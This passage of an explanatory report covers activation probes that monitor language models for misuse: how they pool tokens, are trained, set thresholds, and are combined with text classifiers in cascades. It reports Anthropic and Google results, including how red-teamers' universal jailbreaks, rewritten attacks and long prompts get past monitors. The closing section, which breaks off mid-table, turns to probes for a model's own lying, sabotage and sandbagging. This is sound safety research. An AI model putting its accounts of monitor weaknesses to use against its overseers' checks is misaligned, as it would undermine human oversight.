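These methods respond differently to a single stray token at +6 in harmless text where the other tokens are at −1. A ten-token window containing it has a mean of (6 − 9)/10 = −0.3, which is still on the harmless side. A moving average with α = 0.5 gives the newest token as much weight as all the earlier ones together, so it jumps from −1 to 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, or a score of 0.92 after the sigmoid.

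| Method | 20 harmful tokens in 10,000 | One stray token in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Largest moving average, α = 0.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Largest ten-token mean | 6.0 | −0.3 |
| Largest single logit | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The moving average in the table uses logits, as Kramár and colleagues do. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues first apply the sigmoid to each token, then average the resulting scores, which cannot exceed 1. The stray token then raises the average from 0.27 to 0.63, rather than to 0.92. So two monitors that both use "an exponential moving average with weight 0.5" can give quite different scores for the same text.

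A smaller α also makes the average steadier. With α = 0.12, the moving average has about the same lag as a mean of 16 tokens, and the stray token raises it only to about −0.2. The passage of 20 harmful tokens still raises it to about 5.4. But smoothing can also hide very short harmful passages. Five tokens at +6 give a mean of 2.5 over a ten-token window and −0.1 over the 40-token window McKenzie and colleagues used.

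An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but its score can still be diluted in a long prompt. Suppose that each harmful token gets about 20 times the weight of a harmless one (q·y_t = 3 instead of 0). If 20 tokens in a 100-token prompt are harmful, they have 83% of the total weight, and the score is 4.8. If the same 20 tokens appear in a 10,000-token prompt, they have only 4% of the weight, and the score is −0.7, because there are so many more harmless tokens. Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax to prevent this dilution.

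Taking the highest value has the opposite weakness, because every additional token is another chance for a stray high reading. Long harmless prompts therefore tend to score higher than short ones. Taking the maximum over short windows of tokens is a compromise, since it requires some agreement between neighbouring tokens without averaging over the whole conversation.

### Fitting the probe

Fitting means choosing weights that reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the labels. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy. If p is the probe's score, the loss is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. The loss is much larger for a confident wrong prediction than for an uncertain one. For a harmful example, a score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

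A linear probe has a single best fit, but more complicated designs can end up with different weights depending on their random starting values. Kramár and colleagues trained every design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trains an attention probe from three starting points and averages the three scores. Simple designs also need suitable training settings. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe did much worse than ordinary logistic regression from earlier work, which they attribute to using settings tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. Comparing a complicated design with a poorly trained simple one could easily make the complicated design look better than it is.

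### Labels for unfinished conversations

A probe that reads only the user's request can score it once the whole request is available, but a probe that monitors the model's answer has to give a score after every token, before the answer is complete. This makes training difficult because the labels usually describe a complete request and answer, while the probe has to score partial answers.

Suppose that two exchanges in the training data begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson. One goes on to give instructions for a weapon, so its label is "harmful". The other stays harmless. Throughout the shared opening, the two have identical activations, because a language model computes each activation from the current and earlier tokens only. The probe must therefore give both openings the same score p. If every token counts equally in the loss, each token of the opening contributes

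−log p − log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.5. Training would push the probe to treat a harmless lesson as though it had an even chance of being harmful. In a live system, that could stop many innocent conversations.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues change the training in two ways. The first is logit smoothing. During training, they replace each token's logit with the mean of the latest 16:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

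Averaging over a 16-token window limits the effect of any single token, so the probe needs consistent evidence of harm over a stretch of text. The loss calculation starts at the 16th token, so that every window is full. For an exchange shorter than 16 tokens, the probe averages over all its tokens and makes one prediction.

The other change is a softmax-weighted loss, which counts a position more when the probe considers it more harmful:

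loss = Σ_t c_t × cross-entropy(label, sigmoid(z̄_t))

c_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

The weights c_t add up to 1, and the temperature τ determines how unequal they are. As τ approaches 0, only the most suspicious position counts, and as τ becomes very large, all positions count equally. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use τ = 1.

Suppose an exchange has 100 positions, of which 90 have a smoothed logit of −3 and 10 have a smoothed logit of +4. (Real smoothed logits would rise and fall gradually.) If the exchange is harmful and the ten high positions are the harmful part, these readings are exactly right. If the exchange is harmless, they are a false alarm. The two losses treat these cases very differently:

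| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, so the readings are right | 2.75 | 0.04 |
| Harmless, so the readings are a false alarm | 0.45 | 3.99 |

With equal weights, the correct readings produce six times as much loss as the false alarm, because low scores on the harmless opening increase the loss. Softmax weighting gives the 90 low-scoring positions less than 1% of the total weight, so low scores on the opening add almost nothing to the loss, while the false alarm produces a large loss. This suits a live monitor, where a single alarm at any position can block the rest of an answer.

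Even with this weighting, the probe incurs a high loss if it gives low scores to an entire harmful exchange. If all 100 positions score −3, their weights are equal and the loss is 3.05, so training still pushes the scores up. When the scores differ, the push is strongest where they are already highest, which will often be in the harmful part.

The weights need to depend on the signed value of z̄_t, not its absolute value. If strongly negative logits also got large weights, the 90 low positions in the example would have 77% of the weight, and the loss would again penalise the probe for correctly treating the opening as harmless.

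McKenzie and colleagues' "softmax probe" uses similar weights to combine the tokens' logits into a single score for a complete text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead use the weights only in training, and still get a score at every token. They also tried scoring each position by the highest score so far. This matches what happens when an alarm stops the answer, but during training only the highest-scoring position affects how the probe's weights change, which can make a good fit harder to find. In their tests, smoothing and softmax weighting each helped, and the combination worked best.

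### Setting the threshold

A probe usually separates its training examples better than new ones, so a threshold chosen on the training data will be unreliable. Developers need validation data to choose the threshold and test data to measure the probe's performance.

One way to set a probe's threshold is to fix the false positive rate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set thresholds for their comparisons so that a classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. With 10,000 harmless conversations, this means taking the highest score in each and setting the threshold so that only ten of those scores exceed it. Using the highest score matters because false alarms accumulate over tokens, just as they do over exchanges. If each token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising a false alarm, a conversation of 10,000 tokens would have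 almost a 10% chance of raising at least one.

Kramár and colleagues instead choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of errors. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. Suppose that one threshold gives false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary traffic and misses 20% of attacks, while a lower one gives false alarms on 2% and misses 8%. Their weighted errors are

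(50 × 0.2% + 5 × 20%) / 55 = 2.0%

(50 × 2% + 5 × 8%) / 55 = 2.5%

so the method chooses the higher threshold, even though it misses more than twice as many attacks. The weights express a judgement about how bad each error is, and no calculation can settle that judgement. Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, and raised it because the resulting thresholds missed so many.

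They also drew their validation and test data from different sources, so the test measures how well a threshold works on unfamiliar traffic. A threshold can behave very differently on new traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set a text classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but in its first week of use it refused only 0.038% of real queries. Users saw fewer refusals than planned, but the threshold was higher than it needed to be, and the classifier may have missed attacks that a lower threshold would have caught.

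The threshold also depends on how the probe combines tokens. A probe trained with mean pooling but run with a moving average and a maximum will give higher scores in use than in training, so the developer has to set the threshold using the same calculation as the live system.

### Scoring tokens during generation

A live monitor can update its score for each new token without going back over the conversation. Mean pooling needs only the running total and the number of tokens, and MultiMax needs the highest value so far for each head. A rolling mean needs the last few logits. A moving average needs only its previous value, which is why Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who train with 16-token windows, use one in the live system.

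Attention probes look more demanding, since each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues show that two numbers per head are enough. One is the current weighted average A, and the other is the total weight Z, the sum of exp(q·y) over the tokens so far. When a new token arrives with weight e = exp(q·y) and value v·y, the updates are

new Z = Z + e

new A = A + (e / new Z) × (v·y − A)

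Suppose three tokens each had a weight of 1 and a value of −1, so Z = 3 and A = −1. The next token has a value of 6 and q·y = 2, which gives it a weight of e² ≈ 7.4. Z rises to 10.4, the new token has 71% of the weight, and A rises to about 4.0. The software can then discard the token's activation. In practice it stores the logarithm of Z, because the exponentials can become too large for the computer to represent.

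At each step, the software compares the current value with the threshold. It should act as soon as the value crosses the threshold, because an average can fall again when harmless text follows a harmful passage. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues monitor the request and then the answer as the model writes it. Kramár and colleagues studied only requests, including conversations with several turns, and did not test whether their designs could stop an answer partway through.

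Before letting a monitor block anything, a developer can run a shadow deployment, in which the monitor scores real traffic but nobody acts on the scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did this for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. They also recommend testing the whole system, because bugs in the surrounding software had sometimes let harmful exchanges through. Such bugs can undermine even a good classifier, for example by giving it the wrong text or failing to act when it flags an exchange.

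### What a probe costs to run

A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each weight, so an all-layer linear probe needs

operations per token = 2 × number of layers × entries per activation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues apply this to Gemma 3 27B, using 46 layers and 4,096 entries per layer, and get 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token. They compare this with a separate classifier built from the smaller Gemma 3 4B, which needs about 8 billion, since a language model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token. On these figures, the classifier needs about 21,000 times as much computation as the probe.

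The dimensions they use for Gemma 3 27B are wrong. Ji's printout of the model's structure shows 62 layers and 5,376 entries, so the probe needs 2 × 62 × 5,376 = 666,624 operations, almost 80% more than they calculated. Their figure for the classifier is about right. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3.2 billion parameters for the 4B model plus 0.7 billion in its embedding table, which holds the starting vectors for tokens. Doubling the total gives 7.8 billion operations, or 6.4 billion without the table. The probe needs roughly 10,000 to 12,000 times fewer operations than the classifier, so the conclusion that its compute is negligible still holds.

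A probe that reads one layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 10,800 operations per token, roughly 700,000 times fewer than the classifier. This is close to the millionfold reduction that McKenzie and colleagues report for single-layer probes on a different model. A probe with a small neural network, such as Kramár and colleagues' two layers of 100 units, would take about 1.1 million operations per token on activations the size of Gemma's. That is more than the all-layer linear probe needs, but still several thousand times fewer than the classifier.

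All these comparisons exclude the compute needed to produce the activations. A probe on the model's answer adds almost no delay, since it can run while the model is writing. A separate classifier has to process each new token itself before it can give a score.

### Passing uncertain cases to a second classifier

A probe this cheap can check every exchange and pass the uncertain ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. Kramár and colleagues define such a cascade with two thresholds, a lower one τ₁ and an upper one τ₂:

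- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, treat the exchange as harmless.
- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, use the second classifier's decision.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, treat the exchange as harmful.

Suppose the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ are logits of −2 and 5. The software lets through an exchange that scores −4, sends one that scores 1 to the second classifier, and immediately raises an alarm for one that scores 6. When harmful exchanges are rare, the upper threshold has to be very high because nothing checks the alarms above it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use only a lower threshold in their production system, so the second classifier checks every exchange that scores above it.

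To choose their thresholds, Kramár and colleagues first assume that the second classifier handles every validation example. They then reassign examples to the probe, working inward from the lowest and highest scores, where the probe is most confident. At each step, they take examples from whichever end adds less error per use of the second classifier avoided. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the second classifier is wrong. This produces a list of the best threshold pairs for different budgets.

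McKenzie and colleagues use a different rule. They send on a fixed share of cases, choosing those with probe scores closest to the median. They avoid treating 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty because their probe's scores did not match real probabilities well. But their test data was half high-stakes and half low-stakes. On real traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, the median score would belong to a typical harmless exchange, so a developer would need a different reference point.

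The average cost of a cascade per exchange is

total cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

where f is the share of exchanges that reach the second stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate f from harmless examples alone, since these make up nearly all real traffic. Suppose that the probe costs 0.1% as much as the monitored model and the second classifier 25%. If the probe sends on 5.5% of exchanges, the total is

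0.1% + 0.055 × 25% = 1.5%

compared with 25% for using the second classifier on everything. Almost all of the 1.5% comes from the second stage. Making the probe twice as cheap would save only 0.05 percentage points, while a more accurate probe that sent on half as many exchanges would save 0.7. It is usually worth spending a little more computation on the probe if that makes it more selective.

The formula also accounts for a saving that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. The first stage of their earlier cascade was a text classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and sent on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. In the new system, the first stage is a probe that uses negligible compute and sends on 5.5%, so the total is about 0.055. This is about an eighth of the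 earlier total, which matches the reduction they give. Most of the saving comes from removing the text classifier, which ran on all traffic.

### Averaging the two classifiers

When the second classifier has read an exchange, the system has two opinions about it. It could discard the probe's, but the two may make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues keep both by averaging the logits:

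final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −3. The final logit is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a score of 0.44. If the classifier gives it +1 instead, the final logit is 1.10 + 0.45 = 1.55, or a score of 0.82. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would allow the exchange in the first case and block it in the second. The higher the probe's logit, the lower the classifier's logit can be for the system to block the exchange.

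Averaging logits gives a very confident classifier more influence than averaging scores does. If the probe's logit is 1 and the classifier's is 8, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, averaging the logits gives 4.15, or a score of 0.98 after the sigmoid. Applying the sigmoid first and then averaging the scores gives only 0.85, because a score can't go above 1 however strong the evidence is. McKenzie and colleagues average scores with equal weights, and point out that this assumes the two are on comparable scales. Logits need to be comparable too, since a classifier whose logits are typically twice as large will have twice the influence for the same weight.

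When comparing pairs of classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the weights that did best on the test data, which tends to exaggerate performance. The exaggeration is probably small for the probe and its partner, because equal weights did almost as well. A developer who replaces either classifier still has to check the weights and set the threshold again, because the new classifier's logits may be on a different scale.

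## How well do probes detect misuse of a model?

On test data, well-designed probes detect harmful requests about as well as small or medium-sized language models that cost thousands of times more to run. The best language models usually do somewhat better. Probes have been most useful as the first stage of a cascade. Anthropic and Google have deployed them against misuse. The evidence comes mainly from four studies, three of them by the companies whose models the probes monitor.

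| Study | What the probes detect | Monitored model | What the probes read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Requests for help with biological weapons | A Claude 3 Sonnet model | Prompts |
| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes messages | Llama-3.3-70B | Prompts and conversations |
| Kramár and colleagues | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompts, including earlier turns |
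| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Prompts and answers |

None of the four studies measured how much real misuse a probe prevents. An operator can count the exchanges a probe flags but not the harmful ones it misses, so researchers estimate the misses using attacks they have written or collected.

### Comparisons with text classifiers

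Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with text classifiers of several sizes, all trained on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The text classifiers were smaller relatives of the monitored model and used about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation. The test included about 6,500 harmful prompts. Around 4,000 were dangerous biology questions in altered forms, some of which the training data had not covered. The other 2,500 came from red-teamers and had drawn answers from a Claude model that a separate classifier judged harmful. Some of the harmless prompts came from a collection designed to sound dangerous, so the false positive rates were probably higher than in ordinary use.

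The two best probe designs performed about as well as the 2% classifier, scoring between it and the 9% classifier on log-space AUROC. One took a moving average over tokens, with an assumed compute overhead of 0.1%. The other read the activation after an added question about harm, which raised its overhead to about 3%, so it saved no compute compared with the 2% text classifier. A mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest classifier.

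Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried a method between a probe and a separate classifier. They retrained a copy of the monitored model's final layer to judge prompts, reusing the computation of all the earlier layers. This performed about as well as the 25% classifier, with an assumed computational overhead of a little over 4%. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement. The activations entering the final layer evidently held information about harm that the linear probes missed but a modest amount of extra computation could extract.

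The probes could look better in this comparison than they are, because the small text classifiers might have improved with more training and nobody had attacked the probes directly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might hold up relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating.

McKenzie and colleagues tested probes for high-stakes messages, where a bad answer could do serious harm. This category is broader than misuse and includes, for example, a patient's honest question about a drug. Their results are therefore better evidence of how well probes handle an abstract concept than of how many attackers they would catch. They trained the probes on synthetic messages and tested them on about 6,500 examples from six outside collections, including chatbot conversations, medical records, messages about mental health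 and red-teaming prompts. Half the examples were high-stakes.

The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. They beat language models with 1 billion parameters, and some with 8 or 12 billion, while using about a millionth of the computation. They did worse than the largest models tested, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, which were given a written instruction but no training for the task.

The probes looked weaker when the false positive rate was held to 1%. The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. An 8-billion-parameter model that scored below the probes on AUROC also caught more than they did. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where a false positive directly affects a user. They suggest using probes as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20 to 40%, at which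 the probes catch far more. But a filter that passes on 30% of harmless traffic reduces the compute needed for the second stage by only about two-thirds.

The probes improved considerably with a little training data from the setting where they would be used. Adding 32 labelled examples from the test collections' development data helped, and with more examples the probes outperformed the 70-billion-parameter model. That comparison was uneven because McKenzie and colleagues did not give the text classifiers the same extra training. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned to match its labels for high stakes. The researchers labelled some examples by hand and found substantial agreement with GPT-4o's labels.

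### Requests for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are harder to monitor for than most subjects, because a request to break into a system can look very much like a request to secure one. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, describes them as more difficult than the weapons requests that Anthropic's probes detect.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately made their test data unlike their training data. They trained almost entirely on short, single-turn prompts, with only 41 multi-turn attacks and no very long prompts. They then tested on nine sets of prompts, four harmless and five harmful:

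- The ordinary short prompts are coding requests, while the validation data used to set thresholds contained only ordinary prompts about other things.
- The ordinary long prompts surround such requests with large amounts of code, up to about a million tokens.
- The hard negatives are harmless questions about security, some short and some spread over several turns.
- The attacks are short, long or multi-turn. Two further sets contain short attacks in disguise, one made with publicly known jailbreaks and one by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each request.

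The table compares a mean-pooled linear probe, the probe Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments (which combines attention with ten-token windows), and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test set | Mean linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
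| False alarms: short hard negatives | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms: multi-turn hard negatives | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed: long attacks | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed: multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed: rewritten attacks | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
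| Weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The clearest result is on long attacks, where the mean linear probe missed 99% and the selected probe missed 3%. Judging by the percentages, this test set had 231 prompts, of which the mean linear probe missed 229 and the selected probe missed seven, but the paper gives the size as 436 in one place and 1,718 in another. Neither probe was trained on long prompts, so the improvement came from the selected probe's design, which stops harmless text from diluting a short harmful passage.

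Some other designs caught nearly all long attacks but also flagged many harmless long inputs. A linear probe with a moving average missed only 1.7% of long attacks, but flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. One version of MultiMax, which takes the highest value for each attention head, missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but its training was 22 times more expensive.

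The weighted error uses the weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks, plus a weight of 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, which Kramár and colleagues consider more tolerable. However, the totals in their table only work out if missed attacks also have a weight of 2. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this gives

(50 × 1.0 + 2 × 33.76 + 2 × 57.54) / 114 = 2.04%

where 1.0, 33.76 and 57.54 are the summed percentages for ordinary traffic, hard negatives and attacks, and 114 is the sum of the weights. With the stated weight of 5, the errors would be about 3.1% for Flash, 4.2% for the selected probe and 12.3% for the mean linear probe. The order stays the same, but Flash's lead grows.

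The paper's table doesn't support the claim in its text that one probe, a variant of the selected design, outperforms all the language models. That variant had a weighted error of 2.50%, worse than both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%), and better only than the smaller Flash Lite (3.71%). No probe in the table beats Flash when missed attacks have a weight of 5.

These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. Kramár and colleagues describe their error bars as wide and say they cannot recommend a single best design. They did establish that the selected probe beats the linear ones. They repeatedly sampled from the 100 trained versions of each design, and the selected probe came out ahead every time. Against another leading design, found by an automated search using a language model, it won only 51% of the time. This procedure accounts for luck in training but not for luck in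 which prompts the test contained, and some of the test sets were small.

The selected probe made fewer errors than Flash on four of the nine test sets, Flash made fewer on another four, and they tied on short attacks. Flash did much better on multi-turn and rewritten attacks, where the harmful purpose may be less obvious from any short stretch of text. Flash worked from a written instruction and wasn't trained on examples, so a text classifier trained for the task, like those Anthropic uses, might have done better.

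### Which design choices matter

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their newer probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers sought information about weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. A language model graded how much harmful detail each answer contained, and a classifier stopped an attack if it flagged the exchange at any point. Each classifier used a threshold at which it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

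Under these conditions, about 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe. It did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as well as the larger, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. The WildChat threshold does not reveal this weakness, because a probe that rarely flags everyday conversation can still interrupt chemists and biologists, who are among the users with the most to gain from a model that knows their field.

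Ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, confirmed that logit smoothing, the softmax-weighted loss and reading every layer all helped. A smoothing window of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. The probe needed only about a quarter of the available training exchanges and did not improve with more. Training on yes-or-no labels worked about as well as training on scores from a larger classifier.

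Kramár and colleagues also found that a probe's design affected its error far more than its random starting values did. With typical starting values, their best design had a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the mean linear probe. Picking the best of 100 sets of starting values usually lowered the error by only about 0.3 percentage points.

The two teams made different choices, however, and it isn't clear which would work better on the same data. Google did not test all-layer probes like Anthropic's. Anthropic cut its test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so its ablations don't cover the very long prompts on which Google's simpler probes failed.

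The best way to combine tokens also depends on the task. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests on detecting high-stakes messages, averaging over the whole text worked about as well as any other method, and taking the maximum usually did worse. Whether a message is high-stakes often depends on its whole context, while a request for an attack may take only one sentence.

### Whether probes and text classifiers make different mistakes

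Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used Spearman rank correlation to compare how classifiers rank attacks by how harmful they look. The correlation is 1 when two classifiers' scores put the attacks in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was lower between the probe and the larger text classifier than between the two text classifiers, although all three were trained on the same kind of data.

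This difference made the probe useful in combination with a text classifier. Averaging the probe's scores with those of the larger text classifier stopped clearly more attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two text classifiers gave only a modest improvement despite using more computation. Using the probe to select which exchanges to pass to the text classifier stopped more attacks than the text classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the computation.

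McKenzie and colleagues found that pairing their probe with a weaker, 1-billion-parameter text classifier worked better than using the probe alone, so the classifier probably didn't just repeat the probe's mistakes. With a stronger, 8-billion-parameter classifier, a cascade that used the classifier on only 40% of cases performed as well as the classifier alone. But adding the probe to their best language model, which had 70 billion parameters, saved computation without raising its best score.

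Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash produced a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. They also report a cascade that beats Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The share of prompts sent to Flash can differ from the share of cost because prompts vary greatly in length. Past the best point, sending more prompts to Flash made the result worse because Flash's answers began to replace correct answers from the probe. The saving in cost is much more certain than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars of most of these combinations overlap and the researchers used the test data to find the best point.

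In the earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a moving-average probe or a retrained final layer as a first stage, which cut the compute needed for the strongest classifier more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance. When the whole system could use at most 5% of the monitored model's compute, the probe was the best first stage they tried.

The probe complemented the text classifiers, but this doesn't establish that activations contain evidence of harm that text lacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary written for a wider audience, comes close to claiming that they do when it says the probe can apparently detect things that the external classifier can't. A simpler possible explanation is that the two text classifiers were likely to resemble each other, because both were language models fine-tuned by the same team in the same way.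 A text classifier of a quite different kind might complement them as well as the probe did, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did not test one.

### Results on live traffic

Anthropic developed its current design in steps. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems. The first uses separate classifiers for requests and answers. The second uses one classifier that evaluates each answer together with the request. The third and fourth are cascades.

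| System | Compute, relative to the first | Production traffic refused | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

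The last system uses about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. The cascade of text classifiers had already reduced computation by a factor of 5.4, with much of the reduction coming from a newer model and more efficient software. Replacing the first text classifier with a probe reduced it by a further factor of eight. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% extra compute when it guards Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers it published in 2025.

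During the shadow deployment in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe sent it, so the probe is far from being able to block exchanges on its own.

Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries and contrasts it with 0.38% for the system it published in 2025. The probe system compares less favourably with the other systems in the table. Anthropic's later version of the 2025 design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the two systems between that version and the probe system refused slightly less than the probe system does. Using the probe greatly reduced the compute needed for monitoring, but led to a few more refusals than the cascade it replaced.

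The 0.05% figure is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, so it may include some harmful exchanges, though probably not many. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, a million exchanges would include 10 harmful ones, and at least 490 of the 500 flagged would be harmless.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say that the probe system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Booth reports in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic uses probes as guardrails to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues call that deployment successful, but their error rates come from the test sets described above, so we have no Google figures to compare with Anthropic's for escalated and flagged traffic.

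### Red-teaming

For each of the four systems, Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets a model to answer most harmful questions of a certain kind. The red-teamers had eight target questions about weapons and could earn up to $35,000. Language models graded the answers using a rubric, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's. An attack that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

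Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the probe system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

The probe system had 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which Anthropic reports as the lowest rate of any system it has tested. The rate was 0.009 for the cascade of text classifiers and 0.019 for the oldest design. These rates rest on very few events. If the probe system were as vulnerable as the text cascade, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even if it were as vulnerable as the oldest design, there would be a 12% chance of a result this good. (Both calculations assume that discoveries are independent and occur at a constant rate.) There are too few events to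 show that adding a probe made the system harder to break, though the results are good evidence that it did not make the system dramatically easier to break.

The campaigns also differed in which Claude model the system guarded. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave the red-teamers practice questions with marking schemes, which probably made them more efficient. The probe system may therefore have faced a somewhat tougher test per query than the earlier designs.

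Bounty programmes can miss attacks that experts find. Participants in the programme for the cascade of text classifiers found no attack that worked on all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The probe system has a similar record from its own bounty programme, so experts might also find attacks that its participants missed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions of the system, but do not report what these groups found. The work was peer reviewed and published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, but peer review checks the methods and reasoning and cannot replace an independent attempt to break the system.

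Google's results are less encouraging. The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 21%, so the problem isn't unique to probes. Every method Google tested also missed some of the known jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues call the rewriting test "adaptive red teaming", but in its final form Gemini rewrote each request once, without learning from failures. They found that an earlier version that did learn from failures was no more effective. An attacker who studied the monitor and kept adjusting might well do better than a single automatic rewrite.

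Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers because attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The results above don't test this claim. The 7,000 exchanges came from attacks on other defences, and in the bounty programme the probe worked alongside a text classifier, so its contribution to the system's robustness is unknown. McKenzie and colleagues cite research in which targeted attacks defeated probes, and conclude that relying on a single probe for critical decisions is risky. Many of those attacks require access to the model's parameters, which anyone can get for an open model but people using Claude or Gemini over the internet don't have.

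An attacker who gets past the classifiers may still receive poor help. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under two attacks that had worked against the oldest of the four systems. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. This makes the attacks less useful for building a weapon, which requires many correct answers in a row. But the researchers point out that the difference between the two suggests attackers could find others that reduce the model's abilities less.

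A serious group could put in far more effort than these tests involved. Ten people working 40 hours a week would exceed 1,736 hours in just over a month. They would not have to report what they found, and they could keep using an attack until the developer noticed it. But they would also face obstacles that the bounty programme removed. Anthropic investigates and bans ordinary users who repeatedly set off its safeguards, whereas it invited its red-teamers to keep trying. No published result from these studies measures the net effect of these advantages and obstacles.

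## Can probes detect deception, sabotage or sandbagging by the model itself?

Probes can often detect lying and sabotage when researchers have told the model to do it. Results are mixed when researchers have trained the behaviour into the model, and there is little evidence about behaviour that nobody asked for. Researchers have no collection of confirmed cases in which a capable model formed its own plan to deceive its developers, so they can't yet test whether a probe would detect such a plan.

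| Source of the behaviour | Typical test | Results for probes |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A prompt tells the model to lie, underperform or carry out a hidden task | Usually good, with AUROC up to about 0.99 for sabotage |
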